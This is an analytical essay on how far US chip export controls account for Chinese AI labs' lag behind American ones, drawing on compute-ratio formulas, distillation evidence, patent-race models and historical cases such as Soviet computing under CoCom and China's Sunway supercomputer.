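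Alibaba, which press reports often mention alongside Tencent, did not announce a delayed model. Ganglani (2026) reports in *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, warned that cloud revenue growth could slow from 53 percent to between 30 and 45 percent. Wu said it was "too early" to know the effect on Qwen and that Alibaba's own chips could already support training very large models. He had an incentive to praise those chips because Alibaba plans to list its chip division in Hong Kong.

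Anonymous insiders report the longest delays, which Cornelißen (2026) summarises in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*. They say Z.ai had meant to release GLM-5.5 in November and now hopes to do so by the end of the year, but the release could slip into 2027. Moonshot, which depended on Nvidia chips abroad to develop Kimi K3, might need 12 months or more between top models instead of six if it loses all its foreign compute. That would move Kimi K4 from about January 2027 to the middle of the year. By the lag formula, a company falls six months further behind if it loses about three-quarters of its compute, which is a plausible loss for a company in Moonshot's position. But Cornelißen also blames American companies' new defences against distillation, so the chip rule may not explain the whole delay.

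### Too little money or too few chips?

Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI uses the comparison to show how large a handicap Chinese developers face, but it doesn't show what causes the handicap. A company may buy few chips because it lacks money or because suppliers aren't allowed to sell to it. The two causes also reinforce each other, since investors have less reason to fund a lab that can't buy the chips it needs.

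Chip prices in China can help show whether companies there lack money or chips. If they only lacked money, weak demand should keep prices low, whereas companies that have money but can't get enough chips should bid prices up. EconoTimes reports that prices of controlled chips in China have risen, which suggests that at least some buyers have money but can't get enough chips.

Tencent's accounts suggest the same. In the third quarter of 2026 its capital spending rose 527 percent from a year earlier to 81.4 billion yuan ($12.2 billion), while its profit barely changed at 65.1 billion. That means it invested only about 13 billion yuan in the same quarter of 2025, out of a similar profit, and could have afforded far more AI hardware that year than it bought. Perhaps it couldn't get the chips, or didn't yet think AI was worth the money. Even now it may have trouble spending its budget on the chips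 it wants. Hindustan Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift AI chip spending to Chinese alternatives* (2026) reports that it is considering moving up to half of its Nvidia hardware spending to Chinese suppliers.

Unlike Tencent and Alibaba, MiniMax and Zhipu are start-ups, and Anthropic could outspend most companies anywhere. Unrestricted access to chips would have let them buy better hardware with the money they had, but it wouldn't have made them ten times richer. So a lack of capital probably explains most of the gap between their spending and Anthropic's, while the chip shortage matters more for Tencent and Alibaba.

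### Inexperience and emigration

Chinese developers also started later. DeepSeek was founded in 2023, years after OpenAI began training large language models. A late start should matter less as the latecomer gains experience, and the lag did shrink, from 14 months in 2024 to about six by early 2025. If the controls were starting to take effect over the same period, they would have widened the lag while experience narrowed it. A roughly steady lag since then could therefore mean that the controls do nothing, or that they have cancelled out the gains from experience.

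Talent's effect on the lag is harder to estimate. Epoch AI notes that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. But DeepSeek built its models with a team educated almost entirely in China, and Tencent hired its chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, from OpenAI. The controls also affect where researchers go, because ambitious ones like to work where they can run large experiments. Yao thinks chips are only part of the problem. He told the Beijing summit that Chinese researchers are very good at getting the most out of a few GPUs but lack "a risk-taking spirit to define the next paradigm", which selling them more GPUs might not change.

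### Five changes of policy

The chip controls have changed often enough to provide several possible natural experiments, in which a sudden change of policy affects some people and not others. If the leadership argument is right, tighter controls should lengthen the lag and looser ones should shorten it, after some delay.

Suppose a new rule completely stops the growth of China's physical compute, while American compute keeps growing fivefold a year and both sides' methods improve threefold a year. China then progresses only 40 percent as fast as America (ln 3 / ln 15), and the lag grows by 0.6 months every month. Because measurements of the lag are uncertain by two or three months, the effect would take about five months to become visible. Models already in training would delay it further, so even a total cutoff would take most of a year to show up, and a leaky one would take longer.

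| Change | Predicted lag | When it should show | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022: first controls | Longer | Late 2023 | Peak of 14 months in May 2024 |
| October 2023: ban on A800 and H800 | Longer | Late 2024 | About six months by early 2025 |
| Spring 2025: H20 ban, soon reversed | Slightly longer, then back | Around the end of 2025 | Eight months in December 2025, close to average |
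| January 2026: H200 licences | Shorter | Early 2027 | Too early to tell |
| November 2026: limits on rented compute | Longer | Mid-2027 | Reports of delayed models |

Inexperience is a more likely cause of the lag in the first row than the controls, because China had nearly the best chips in the world for most of the time the lag was growing. The officials who wrote the 2022 rule expected it to leave Chinese buyers with the V100, a chip from 2017. They didn't know that Nvidia could alter finished chips by blowing tiny electrical fuses on them, which is how it turned the A100 into the A800 so quickly. Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem by December 2022, but the fix didn't come until October 2023. Nvidia's sales to China in the intervening year exceeded $9 billion, though not all of that was for AI chips.

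Chinese companies still had the chips they had bought before the government closed the loophole, so the shrinking lag in the second row is not clear evidence that the controls failed. DeepSeek says it trained V3, its December 2024 model, on H800s, which Nvidia had by then been barred from selling it for over a year. China's supply of compute also kept growing, since smugglers were moving H100s on a large scale by early 2024 and Nvidia was legally selling the H20. According to one researcher's rough estimate in EconoTimes, chips that evaded the controls now make up about a third of the AI compute inside China, and licensed or earlier imports make up another third.

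Reasoning models also complicated the comparison, because they brought an unusually large gain in efficiency just as the effect of the October 2023 rule should have appeared. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with perhaps a tenth of the compute that OpenAI used for o1, though Epoch's figure for o1 is little more than a guess. A gain that large could have hidden several months of added lag.

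The H20 ban was too short to be a good test. Even if it had stopped all growth in Chinese compute for four months, it would have added only about 2.4 months to the lag, which is within the measurement error. Once sales resumed, Beijing discouraged companies from buying the H20, and it also reportedly urged some to pause H200 purchases. By November 2026 Nvidia had stopped shipping the H200 to China, according to Chan. If few H200s arrived, an unchanged lag in 2027 won't show that selling chips is harmless.

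That leaves the rule on rented compute. Chan cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that foreign data centres could supply about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027. If China lost all of that compute without replacing any, the compute ratio would rise by half and the lag would grow by just under two months. So the national lag may barely change even if the rule works as intended. The effect should be much easier to see in the companies that rent the most.

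Developers' behaviour responds to the controls faster than their models do. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, counted how often programmers copied language-model projects on the code-sharing site GitHub to work on them. Around major American policy changes, copying rose by 0.143 copies per project per week for projects associated with China, against 0.012 for American ones. The difference was largest around export controls on advanced chips. Chinese research also shifted after 2022 towards methods that save compute. These correlations suggest that the controls changed what people worked on even while chips were still getting through, though Chinese developers were turning to open models for other reasons too.

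### Would China have led without the controls?

Allen thinks it "entirely possible" that China would already have been ahead of the United States by early 2025 if it could have bought chips freely. He says that before the controls, leading Chinese companies produced more AI patents than their American counterparts, published nearly as many highly cited papers and spent nearly as much on data centres. In his view, chips were the main thing China lacked after the controls began.

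Patents and papers are weak evidence, because China had plenty of both and still didn't build the first strong language models. The claim about spending would matter more, but it is hard to reconcile with another fact in Allen's paper. In mid-2022, when Chinese companies could still buy Nvidia's best chip, High-Flyer owned about 10,000 of them, and only four other companies in China had that many. OpenAI used about 25,000 to train GPT-4. A handful of Chinese companies might have caught up quickly once ChatGPT showed what the chips could do, but they weren't about to take the lead when the controls began.

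Allen's scenario also requires a very large shift in chips. America now has 70 percent of the world's compute and China has 10 percent, so 30 percentage points would have to move from America to China to make them equal. China could lead with less compute if its methods were better, and DeepSeek has shown that a Chinese lab can invent good methods. Still, free trade in chips would more likely have produced a closer race than a Chinese lead.

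Others argue that the controls have made little difference. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) pointed out that large Chinese companies were still getting restricted chips and had learned to train excellent models on weaker ones. Its main example was Tencent, which had just released a strong model, Hunyuan-Large. This was a fair description of 2024. But two years later Tencent expected a delay when it lost access to foreign compute, so companies evidently still needed the best chips despite better software. The early controls may have made little difference because Chinese companies could still get restricted chips.

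A bolder claim is that the controls have helped China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Brookings article arguing that they "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress, because engineers with few chips have to learn to use them well. Allen replies that every AI company, American or Chinese, already had a strong financial reason to save compute. DeepSeek also published its methods, so American companies could use them on far more chips. Scarcity would have helped China overall only if it led to savings that were greater than the compute China lost and that American companies couldn't copy, and there is no sign of such savings.

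### How strong a claim?

There is good evidence that a shortage of advanced chips slows Chinese developers and that the controls cause much of the shortage. Liang and Lau both blamed the supply of chips, and the prices and Tencent's accounts fit what they said. The strongest evidence, though, is from November 2026. It supports the prediction that tighter controls will lengthen the lag in 2027, but it can't show how much the leakier controls of 2022 to 2025 contributed to the lag researchers have already measured.

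It seems reasonable to estimate that the controls added two to five months to the lag in those years. This assumes that without them, Chinese companies would have bought five to 15 percentage points more of the world's compute, which is a plausible guess. Since the lag has been about six months, the controls might explain anywhere from a third of it to most of it. They could explain all of it only if money and experience made no difference.

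The next year could narrow this range, because the November rule affects some companies much more than others. Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, expects Z.ai and Moonshot to suffer most and thinks DeepSeek could be better placed, since it has used Huawei chips for some of its work. American defences against distillation should affect both DeepSeek and Moonshot, since Anthropic has accused both companies of distilling its models. If Moonshot falls well behind its previous schedule in 2027 while DeepSeek stays on schedule, the loss of chips is the more likely cause. If both slip by the same amount, distillation may have mattered more than the chips.

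## What could let the follower take the lead?

According to the lag formula, a follower stays behind for as long as it has less effective compute than the leader. China might close the gap with its own chips, or American companies might choose to slow down, but a follower that stays short of chips needs another way to overtake the leader. In its essay on compute-poor companies, Epoch AI considers three: inventing better methods than the leader, copying the leader's methods, and training on the outputs of the leader's models. Only invention can put the follower ahead, because a follower that has caught up has nothing left to copy. Copying still helps, since a follower that is already close needs a smaller invention to get ahead.

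### What a model can learn from a stronger one

DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's small Qwen2.5 models on answers from its own reasoning model, R1. The table gives their scores on two sets of maths problems (AIME and MATH) and one of science questions (GPQA). Active parameters are those a model uses for each word it processes.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
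| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B, trained on R1 | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 7B, trained on R1 | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B, trained on R1 | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

All the students scored below their teacher on every test, but distillation reduced the compute they needed. Epoch AI estimates that it cut pre-training compute several-fold for a given GPQA score and by a factor of a hundred or more for a given MATH score. The difference between these reductions suggests that distillation transfers some skills much better than others, so neither figure is a good guide to general ability.

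Evidence on how much compute distillation saves in training broadly able models is thin. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as much text. Distillation was only part of its recipe, so distillation can't have saved more than a factor of six. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only 56 percent of the time. But the mini models are worse at recalling facts. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the compute needed for broad ability several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

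Chinese companies don't seem to lack model outputs to train on. DeepSeek needed about 4 billion tokens, or fragments of words, to distil R1. If Anthropic's accusations are right, MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. But to reason well in many settings, a model usually also needs reinforcement learning, or learning from its own trial and error. The follower has to supply the compute for that itself.

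Followers may also reach the frontier by buying the leaders' training data. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* cites insiders in Beijing who say that an American lab might pay $10 million for expert-labelled data and get one or two months of exclusive use. Chinese labs then allegedly buy part of the same data for $1 million to $2 million. These are off-the-record anecdotes, but they would explain a lag of a few months without any difference in talent. They would also explain why it is hard to get ahead this way, since a model trained on the data learns what the American lab wanted its own model to learn.

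### How good would an invention have to be?

A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute needs methods ten times as efficient to draw level, and slightly better ones to lead. To see how demanding that is, one can ask how far ahead in methods the follower would have to be:

```
months ahead = 12 × ln R / ln m
```

Here *R* is the compute ratio and *m* is the factor by which the leader's methods improve each year. The standard estimate of *m* is 3, and Ho's higher estimate is 10.

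| Compute ratio | Months ahead, if methods improve 3× a year | If they improve 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 6 |
| 6 | 20 | 9 |
| 10 | 25 | 12 |
| 17 | 31 | 15 |

At the standard rate of algorithmic progress, a Chinese laboratory with a tenth of the computing power would need to use methods in December 2026 that American companies won't have until early 2029. One invention will rarely be enough, because most of the innovations from 2012 to 2023 that researchers have tested separately each cut the computing power needed by less than half. The laboratory would need at least four of that size, all unknown to the leader.

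If a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute found a method that made training 20 times as efficient, it would have twice the leader's effective compute and be about three months ahead. Once the leader adopted the method and trained a new model with it, the leader would be ten months ahead again. That might not take long. Epoch AI has heard, though only by word of mouth, that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method within about two weeks of the announcement of o1. If the training run then took three months, the follower's lead might last only a little longer than that. Even a lead that short would refute the claim that a follower never goes first.

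A shortage of computing power might encourage the follower to invent something that puts it ahead. Epoch AI points out that a risky idea that fails in a huge training run wastes a lot of money, so the richest laboratories may stick to what they know works. But they can also run many more small experiments and have more good researchers. Epoch AI thinks they are more likely to invent faster than laboratories with less computing power, but doesn't rule out an exception on the scale of reasoning models.

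Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, goes further, telling The Cipher Brief that efficiency and raw compute "aren't substitutes at the frontier", where a developer needs both. The formula treats them as perfect substitutes. Rasser is right about methods such as the Transformer, which bring their largest gains in large training runs, but a method that cut the compute needed by a factor of 20 even in modest runs would be a substitute for raw compute.

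### What DeepSeek and Moonshot invented

Chinese laboratories have produced original methods. One is DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (MLA), which compresses the data a language model stores about all the text it has processed so far. This data takes up a lot of memory in a long conversation, so compressing it lets each chip serve more users. That is especially valuable in China, which is short of high-bandwidth memory.

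DeepSeek's group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) makes reinforcement learning cheaper. The usual method trains a second model to estimate how well the first should be doing. In GRPO, the model instead answers each problem several times, and the computer compares each answer with the rest of the group:

```
advantage = (score - group average) / group standard deviation
```

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely, and the second model is no longer necessary.

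Moonshot's MuonClip adapts Muon, a training algorithm from independent researchers in the West, by adding a limit that keeps very large runs from becoming unstable. AI Proem also mentions Moonshot's large-scale production of synthetic data for agents and Z.ai's system for speeding up reinforcement learning.

All of these save memory or compute, or make training more reliable. None has given a Chinese model an important general capability before any American model had it. Some American companies may already have had similar methods and kept them secret, which would make the Chinese versions original but not first.

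Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has long been sceptical. In February 2025 he said he saw no "silver bullet" in DeepSeek's work and that the company was "not an outlier on the efficiency curve" (Fortune, 2025). He noted that DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million seemed to cover only the final run. In January 2026 he said that Chinese laboratories had yet to innovate beyond the frontier. Google competes with these laboratories, but the models released so far still support his view.

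Chinese researchers could invent a great deal and still never lead, so his remark doesn't imply that they only copy. If a follower with a tenth of the compute invents methods that cut its compute needs by a factor of three, and keeps them to itself, its lag falls from about ten months to five, but it still doesn't lead. The lack of a Chinese lead is therefore weak evidence about how inventive Chinese researchers are, and better evidence that their inventions haven't cut compute needs by a factor of ten.

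### When extra compute stops mattering

A follower might also benefit if additional compute gradually became less useful. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that this will happen. They measure ability by loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next word of a text, and use a standard estimate of how it falls with effective compute *C*:

```
loss = 1070 × C^(-0.155) + 1.7
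```

A language model's loss, which measures its error in predicting text, never falls below 1.7 however much compute a developer uses, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Gundlach and colleagues compare a "meek" developer, who always spends $1,000 on a training run, with a leader who starts at $1,000 and raises spending 3.6-fold a year. Both benefit from better chips and methods. By their formula, the gap in loss peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years and shrinks to 0.09 after ten, even though the leader is by then spending over 300,000 times as much.

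A Chinese developer with a constant tenth of the leader's compute would do much better than that. At the growth rates used earlier, its gap in loss would shrink by about a third every year, but its lag would stay at ten months. This is because the shape of the curve affects how much better the leader's model is, not how long the follower takes to reach the same point.

Whether the shrinking gap matters depends on what people want from the models. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a follow-up from the same group, show that under exponential growth the gap eventually vanishes on any measure with a maximum, such as the percentage of correct answers. On most measures without a maximum, it persists or grows. The same models can show both patterns. In one of their examples, halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much compute, which means that a follower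 with a tenth of the compute makes about 1.4 times as many errors as the leader. Suppose a task consists of many steps and one error ruins it:

| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per 1,000 steps, early | 10 | 14 |
| Longest task with even odds of success | 69 steps | 49 steps |
| Errors per 1,000 steps, later | 1 | 1.4 |
| Longest task with even odds of success | 693 steps | 495 steps |

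The difference in error rates falls from 4 to 0.4 per thousand steps, while the difference in task length grows from 20 steps to almost 200. The models will soon seem equally reliable on short questions, even as the gap widens for users who want an agent to work alone for a week.

Flat results on a benchmark are therefore poor evidence that compute has stopped mattering. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) finds that ten times as much compute adds only one or two percentage points to frontier scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge. But its fitted curve levels off near 95 percent, so there was little left to gain. Gundlach and colleagues are also unsure whether their argument holds for reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which can help models do more than imitate human text. Their comparison of large and small models was inconclusive, with a gap that looked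 constant or growing.

Fogelson and colleagues conclude that compute controls can sustain a durable gap where ability has no maximum useful level, but only delay a rival where it does. Neither case puts the follower in front, but flattening returns could do so indirectly. Luck affects every training run, and when compute makes little difference to the result, a lucky follower can beat an unlucky leader. If the extra performance stopped bringing in revenue, American companies would also have less reason to keep buying chips, and the ratio of their compute to the follower's might shrink.

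### One project against several

The United States has about six times as much compute as Chinese firms can use, but no American company has all of it. If China concentrated its compute in a single project, the ratio that mattered would be

```
project ratio = national ratio × leader's share / follower's share
```

where each share is the part of the country's compute that goes to its largest project. Suppose the largest American company has 30 percent of the American total and the Chinese project has everything. These shares are invented, but they would reduce a national ratio of six to 1.8, or a lag of under three months. If the American company also used half its compute to serve customers and the Chinese project served none, the ratio would be 0.9, and China would have the larger project.

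China has access to enough chips for a very large project. Huawei's sales up to March 2026, smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad add up to roughly 2.6 million H100-equivalents, not counting chips China imported legally. Colossus 2 has about 1.1 million. But about a million of China's total are rented, and the November 2026 rule may take many of those away. The rest are of several kinds and are spread across many places, and DeepSeek's failed attempt to train a model on Huawei chips shows that owning them isn't enough. The Chinese government would also have to take chips from companies that already struggle to serve their customers. And if Washington saw the project coming, it could concentrate American compute too.

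Pooling research would be easier. Final training runs use only a small part of a laboratory's R&D compute, so ten laboratories that shared their experimental results could avoid a lot of duplicated work. This already happens to some extent through open models. Sources told the newsletter AI Proem that leading Chinese laboratories build on DeepSeek's releases, and one described colleagues who found that months of their own experiments could produce worse results than waiting for the next release. The newsletter treats these claims as unverified, and they seem exaggerated in Moonshot's case, since Moonshot made Kimi K2.5 by further training its own base model on about 15 trillion tokens.

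Outside developers also improve open models for free. Jin and colleagues found that the best modified versions of open models repeatedly matched or beat the originals of the same size. The improvement shrank as models grew, so volunteers contribute least near the frontier. Open releases also help American companies. A closed national project would keep its inventions to itself for longer but lose the outside help.

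### A lead in one field

A developer with little compute could concentrate on a single skill. If it used half its training compute on hacking, for example, and a leader with ten times as much used 5 percent, they would be level in that field. Distillation can also save far more compute on a narrow skill than on general ability, as the MATH results suggest, though it can only bring the follower up to its teacher's level.

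Kimi K3's first place in building web pages is an example of a lead in one narrow area. Anastasios Angelopoulos, the head of Arena, which produces that ranking, said K3 marked the moment when open Chinese models were surpassing closed American ones (O'Brien, 2026, *Chinese AI model takes US tech industry by surprise*). But Moonshot, K3's developer, acknowledged that the model trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall (Gizmodo, 2026, *China Just Dropped Another Bomb on America's Frontier AI Companies*).

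Narrow leads like this don't refute the leadership argument, but a Chinese model would refute it by being the first to break into a well-defended network unaided, whatever its average score. Such a model would be hard to build because hacking depends on many other skills, including programming, planning and recovering from mistakes, so a developer can't focus on hacking alone. Cybersecurity is also among the fields where Chinese models have been furthest behind. But a government that wanted one dangerous capability might care little about its model's other abilities, and the model wouldn't appear in public rankings.

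### When does a follower overtake, and when does it give up?

Economists have studied similar contests between companies racing for a patent. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues examined why some companies that fall behind keep competing while others withdraw. In their simplest model, a company's chance of making the discovery rises with its experience, all companies gain experience at the same rate, and the race is worth running for one company but not for two. A company that starts even slightly late therefore drops out at once. It could still win by luck, but it knows that it can never become the favourite and that the leader will outlast it.

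In the next version of the model, the follower can hide what it is doing. Each company chooses its speed for the next period without seeing the other's choice, and going twice as fast costs more than twice as much. A follower two or more steps behind still gives up, but a follower one step behind sometimes speeds up, hoping that the leader is going slowly.

Suppose the prize is worth 100, a normal step costs 8 and a double step costs 20. The leader is one step from the finish and the follower is two. If the leader always took the normal step, the follower would take a double step and tie. If the leader always took the double step, the follower would give up and the leader would have wasted money. Both therefore have to be unpredictable, and in equilibrium the leader takes the normal step 40 percent of the time and the follower takes the double step 24 percent of the time, so the follower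 ties in about one race in ten. The follower's chance shrinks towards zero as the delay in seeing the rival's moves does, and the follower drops out unless the two are level. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) extended this kind of theory to rivals whose progress is private and changes unpredictably.

Secrecy alone wouldn't help a Chinese laboratory much, because this model assumes that the follower can run twice as fast, and a laboratory short of chips usually can't. The model best fits a secret national project, which could reach that speed. Satellites might spot the project's data centres, but they couldn't show what it was training.

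In Fudenberg and colleagues' other version, the race has two stages, a preliminary invention and then the final one. A follower lucky enough to make the preliminary invention first takes the lead, and the former leader may then give up instead. Reasoning models were an invention of this kind, and a Chinese laboratory might conceivably have developed them first. But in this version of the race, each company has to make the preliminary invention for itself, whereas DeepSeek and others followed OpenAI within months. When inventions spread that quickly, a follower that takes the lead is less likely to keep it, and a company that falls behind has less reason to quit.

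Chinese AI laboratories have kept going despite spending years several steps behind, contrary to the prediction that distant followers give up. They can still make money in second place by selling a cheaper model that is almost as good, and no single patent would end the competition.

The economist Philippe Aghion and his co-authors built a different model, in which a laggard must match the leader's technology before it can try to pass it. Much of AI works like this, since a laboratory that can't build a good reasoning model is unlikely to build systems that depend on one. But Chinese carmakers took the lead in electric cars without first catching up with foreign makers in petrol cars, and a new approach to AI might likewise make the leader's experience less useful.

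How much warning the United States would get depends on which model is right. If progress goes step by step, the lag should shrink to almost nothing before China takes the lead, so a lag of about six months is somewhat reassuring. If a lucky invention can put a laboratory ahead of its rivals, China could take the lead while the measured lag was still six months.

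## Has denying a rival its inputs kept it behind before?

Past attempts to hold back a rival's technology have had mixed results. The Soviet Union stayed behind in computers for decades under a Western embargo. China already had the world's fastest supercomputer when the United States cut off some of China's chip supply in 2015, and a year later China had a faster one built on Chinese processors. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did, although the United States had tried to gain control of the world's best uranium ore.

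### Soviet computers: from one year behind to eight

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. CoCom had 17 members at its peak, according to The Insider. Computers were among the goods it controlled most tightly.

The Soviet Union started close to the frontier. *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (Goodman, 1979) dates the first Soviet stored-program computer, which kept its instructions in memory, to 1951. The first American ones had appeared a year earlier. The lag then grew for two decades. The last two rows of the table use first-delivery dates from the CIA's declassified assessment *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985).

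| American machine | Soviet counterpart | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| First stored-program computers, 1950 | MESM, 1951 | 1 year |
| First large commercial transistor computer, 1958 | M-220, late 1964 | 6 years |
| IBM System/360, 1965 | Ryad-1, from 1972 | 7–8 years |
| IBM System/370, from 1970 | Ryad-2, from the late 1970s | 7–8 years |

Most of the lag therefore developed before the Soviet Union began copying IBM, and Goodman thinks much of it was the country's own choice. The technical secrets of the transistor spread quickly through the West. The Soviet military knew what its American counterpart was doing and could have had better machines sooner if it had pressed for them. IBM built over 14,000 of its 1400-series computers between 1960 and 1963, while the Soviet Union built perhaps 3,000 M-20s and M-220s in about 15 years.

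### Copying a moving target

By the 1960s Soviet planners wanted a family of computers that could all run the same programs, so that a factory could move to a bigger machine without rewriting its software. Their own attempt, the Ural-10 series, was hard to program and sold poorly. IBM's System/360 computers did the same job far better, and IBM had built more than 35,000 of them by 1970. The Soviet Union announced its Ryad project in December 1967, and by 1969 it had agreed with its East European allies to follow IBM's design.

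The main attraction was software. IBM and its customers had spent billions of dollars writing programs for the System/360, and any computer that used the same instructions could run them. The embargo could do little to block access to this software, because thousands of customers around the world had it and some East European countries had legally bought small System/360s with the programs included.

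But the bloc couldn't start copying a machine until IBM had shown that it worked, and then it had to build its own version:

```
lag = time to choose a proven product + time to copy it
```

Ryad, the Soviet bloc's copy of the IBM System/360, lagged the original by seven years. Two of those years came before the project was announced in 1967 and five came after. Measured from the 1969 agreement instead, the split is four years before and three after. Copying reduced the risk of failure more than it saved time. According to Goodman, the bloc took as long to develop Ryad as IBM had taken to develop the original, although the project involved several hundred thousand people.

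If copying always takes seven years, the follower stays seven years behind however fast the leader improves, but the faster the leader improves, the worse the follower's machines are by comparison. IBM brought out the System/370 about six years after the System/360, so the System/360 was already out of date when the Soviet bloc began making its first copies.

It was also hard to stop copying, because the more programs the bloc adopted, the more it stood to lose by choosing a different design. In *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980), the CIA concluded that the bloc had committed itself to IBM's architecture and predicted that the lag would grow. Measured by first deliveries, it hadn't grown by 1985, but the CIA thought that accounting for the number and quality of the machines would add about four years, for a total of 11 or 12 years.

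Mikhail Sulim, a former deputy minister of the Soviet radio industry, later said that "of the two possible paths of development, we chose the wrong one". *Minding the Gap* (Cappiello, 2010), a history thesis that quotes him, argues that the decision crippled a talented research community and made Soviet progress depend on the country's adversaries. The thesis seems right about the damage, but the Ural-10 gives little reason to think the other path would have closed the gap.

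Copying doesn't always leave a country behind. Goodman notes that Japanese companies copied IBM's architecture more successfully than anyone else, and by 1985 Japan was making memory chips as advanced as America's. Unlike the Soviet Union, Japan had competing companies and open trade with the United States.

### The embargo or the plan?

The Soviet Union faced an embargo and also had a planned economy, so the size of its lag isn't enough to tell which caused it. Cases in which Moscow got the technology anyway are more useful. In December 1976 a Japanese company handed over a complete factory in Yerevan for making plated-wire memory, a radiation-resistant computer memory. The factory could make 120 million bits a year, but in its first 18 months it made fewer than 8 million, or about 4 percent of capacity. The CIA attributed this to poor Soviet metals, not the Japanese equipment.

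Soviet computers also stood idle for reasons that had nothing to do with the West. Goodman quotes a 1977 report on an institute in Uzbekistan whose Ryad computer kept overheating because the room had no air conditioning. The institute's machines ran three hours a day, against a norm of fifteen. Planners judged computer factories mainly by how many processors they made, so managers had little reason to supply printers, disks or repairs.

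Levin, Hsu and Cho (2023) point out in *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China* that Washington relaxed its controls in 1969 and tightened them about ten years later, yet the gap didn't close in between. They attribute most of the gap to Soviet institutions and report that even studies designed to find an effect of the controls found no substantial one. This suggests that the controls weren't the main cause, but the relaxed rules still covered the best computers, so the period doesn't show what would have happened under free trade.

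*Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) argues that the CoCom embargo failed to keep key technologies from the Soviet Union, and that export control systems tend to grow over time, which weakens enforcement. A CIA economist cited in the Foreign Service Journal (2025) recalled that the agency was "consistently bearish" about export controls, partly because the Soviet Union could usually find substitutes within its own bloc.

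There is also a case that denial helped keep the Soviet Union behind. The National Academies explained in the 1980s that denial was meant to make Moscow pay for its own military research, including dead ends it could have avoided by using Western results. The CIA also believed that acquiring a complete factory or detailed production know-how could narrow a particular gap, at least for a while. Denial mattered most for hardware that was hard to copy. A team needed one to four years to reverse-engineer a microprocessor, while a beginner could copy a program immediately. The Soviet Union was about ten years behind in high-performance disk drives and was trying hard to get foreign help with them.

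Cappiello attributes more effect to the embargo, but her account also supports the argument for selling. She links the Soviet decision to give up much of the country's own computer research to an American decision, made within months of it, to let Eastern Europe license production lines for weak computers. If she is right, limited access made the Soviet Union more dependent than a complete ban would have. Overall, the evidence suggests that CoCom lengthened the lag in some kinds of hardware, but that the Soviet Union would have been years behind even without it.

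### The supercomputer that didn't need Intel

China's supercomputers are a harder case for those who defend denying a rival its inputs. The TOP500 list, the usual measure, ranks the world's publicly known supercomputers twice a year by how fast they solve a huge set of linear equations. It gives their speeds in petaflops (a million billion calculations a second) or exaflops (a thousand petaflops).

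| Speed | First American machine | First Chinese machine | China's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 petaflop | June 2008 | June 2010 | 2 years behind |
| 10 petaflops | June 2012 | June 2013 | 1 year behind |
| 50 petaflops | June 2018 | June 2016 | 2 years ahead |
| 1 exaflop | May 2022 | 2021, reportedly | About 1 year ahead |

In June 2013, the fastest supercomputer in the world was China's Tianhe-2, which ran on Intel chips and reached 34 petaflops. In February 2015, the US Commerce Department restricted exports to the university that had built it and to three supercomputing centres, saying that Tianhe machines were thought to be used for work on nuclear explosives. Intel could no longer supply the chips for a planned upgrade.

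Tianhe-2 stayed first on the list until June 2016, when another Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight in Wuxi, overtook it at 93 petaflops. TaihuLight used 40,960 Chinese processors. Each could do about 3 trillion calculations a second, which made it roughly as fast as Intel's newest supercomputing chip at the time. TaihuLight held first place until the American machine Summit passed it two years later.

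The restrictions didn't cause this success, since 16 months is too short to design a processor and build a supercomputer around it. The Sunway project had already put an earlier Chinese processor into a large machine in 2011. The US had cut one group of institutions off from one foreign supplier, while another group was close to finishing a machine that didn't need that supplier. The restrictions also didn't limit China's access to most chipmaking equipment. They did hurt their direct target, Tianhe-2, whose upgrade came at least two years late and used Chinese accelerators instead of Intel's.

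TaihuLight was less successful than its ranking suggests. Its designers had economised on memory, which matters little for the TOP500 test but a lot for many scientific programs. On a second test that moves more data, it reached 0.37 petaflops, compared with 0.58 for the older Tianhe-2. Still, researchers did first-rate science on it, and a Chinese team won the field's main prize that year. A country could therefore lead on a published measure with chips that were worse in other ways.

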